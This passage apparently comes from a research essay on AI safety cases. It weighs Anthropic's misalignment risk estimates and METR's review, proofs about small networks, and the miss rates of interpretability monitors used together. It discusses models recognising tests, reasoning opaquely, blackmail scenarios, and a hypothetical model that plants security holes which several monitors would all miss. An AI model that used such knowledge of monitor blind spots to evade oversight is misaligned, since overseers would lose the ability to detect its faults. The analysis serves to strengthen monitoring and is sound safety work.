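| Evidence | Anthropic's estimate of unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
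| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |
| Overall claim | Very unlikely |

The first three rows bear on p in the formula, which is how likely a fault was before anyone tested the model. The fourth row, the alignment assessment, corresponds to the reading. The overall claim is stronger than any of the four supporting claims, so the evidence for them has to be at least partly independent. If the company's confidence in earlier models came from the same sort of assessment, the evidence in the first and fourth rows would miss some of the same faults, and together the two rows would support the overall claim less than they appear to.

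Anthropic makes a weaker claim about misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, arguing that the expected harm is low, not that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. This seems right, because no set of tests can include every context. The report lists among its limitations that such faults may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

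METR's staff reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples omitted from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

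The review describes itself as relatively lightweight and relies only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The review assesses Anthropic's whole argument, so it isn't a verdict on the J-lens. But the worry that the methods might give the same result even if the risk were higher is the same as the worry about c.

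An argument from limited capabilities avoids that problem. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, it doesn't matter whether a monitor could read the plan. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview likewise examined whether the model could reason opaquely and keep secrets. But such arguments get weaker with each more capable model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company had just raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". As capabilities grow, a safety case will have to rely more on evidence about what models are disposed to do, and the unknown coverage of readouts will matter more.

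### Proofs about small networks

A formal proof can cover every input, which no collection of clean readings can. Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Suppose an operator needs to be sure that y never exceeds 1. Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so bounding them separately proves only that y is at most 2. A better proof uses the fact that the two terms are never both positive. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second term is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. The other case is the same with the inputs exchanged. So y never exceeds 1, and the operator can establish this without testing any inputs.

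The proof doesn't depend on whether the network represents anything in a readable form, so it has no equivalent of c. It would also hold for a habit. Understanding the mechanism still helps, because it led to the tighter bound. Tsilivis and colleagues' result on parity is another proof of this kind.

Proving anything about a large language model is much harder. Checking every input is impractical, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 5 × 10⁵¹ prompts of eleven tokens. A proof can cover whole groups of inputs at once, but it then has to bound the error at each layer, and over dozens of layers these bounds tend to become too loose to be useful. For the two-term network, the bound was already twice as large as necessary after one layer.

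A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. "The output is at most 1" is exact, but nobody has written a formula that is true of every deceptive answer and no honest one. Even with unlimited computing power, a proof about deception would depend on how well its definition matched what people mean by the word. For now, proofs can certify narrow properties of small networks, while readouts provide uncertain evidence about the broad properties that operators of large models care about.

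### Combining tools with different blind spots

No single readout has known coverage, so it makes sense to use several tools. Nanda welcomes even unreliable techniques because they can confirm each other. They help less if they miss the same faults.

In the earlier example, the monitor misses 43% of faults, counting those outside the readable part. Suppose a second tool misses 40%. If m₁ and m₂ are these two rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, both tools miss a fault with probability

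m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

The table assumes that each tool has a false-alarm rate of 2% and that their false alarms are independent.

| Relationship between the misses | Faults that both tools miss | Risk after two clean readings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17% | 0.9% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 29% | 1.6% |
| The first tool also misses everything the second misses | 40% | 2.1% |

If the two tools' misses are independent, the second tool cuts the remaining risk from 2.3% to 0.9%. If their misses overlap completely, it barely reduces the risk, even though it is slightly better than the first tool when used alone.

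The J-lens and the template lens probably overlap a good deal because both measure dispositions to say particular words, though the template lens also covers longer words. The J-lens and NLAs differ more, but Nanda expects their results to be correlated. SAEs don't depend on the vocabulary, so they may capture concepts that have no token. But they are also likely to lack an entry for a rare concept, and a rare plan could easily lack a short name too.

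A monitor that checks what a model does seems more independent of the J-lens. A coding habit that bypasses the J-space still produces code that a reader or an automated test can examine. The J-lens, in turn, might reveal a plan before the model has acted on it, when the text contains nothing suspicious. It can also help to judge behavioural tests, as it did in the blackmail scenario.

Nanda sees the J-lens as a backup for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Models currently need to write down intermediate steps to solve the hardest problems, so reading those steps is very useful. As models learn to do more between one token and the next, they will need to write down fewer steps, and Nanda doesn't think this monitoring will work forever. The two tools complement each other best if the steps that models stop writing down can still be read from the activations. If training removes those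 steps or makes them automatic, both tools will stop detecting them at the same time.

Tools can share a blind spot for reasons unrelated to how they read activations. Researchers often test them on the same few model organisms, and may tune all of them to those organisms' faults. Supervised probes and lists of alarm words both depend on someone having thought of the fault. If one AI model reads the output of every tool, as the automated investigator built on Opus 4.6 could, a mistake in its judgement affects the results from all of them.

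Researchers could measure some of this overlap by running several tools on the same model organisms and counting how often all of them fail. Few evaluations report this count, although it matters more to a safety case than which tool scores best. The count would cover only implanted faults, so it would be a rough guide to real ones.

The blind spots are most likely to coincide when a fault is well practised and its results look like ordinary work. Suppose a model has learned to leave a certain kind of security hole in its code without representing a reason for it. The J-lens might show only programming terms, and an NLA might describe a routine coding task. A human reviewer, if they noticed the hole, would see a common mistake. An operator could collect clean results from all three and still know little more than after the first. A tool that tests the code for security holes, without considering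 what the model was thinking, would have a better chance of finding this one.
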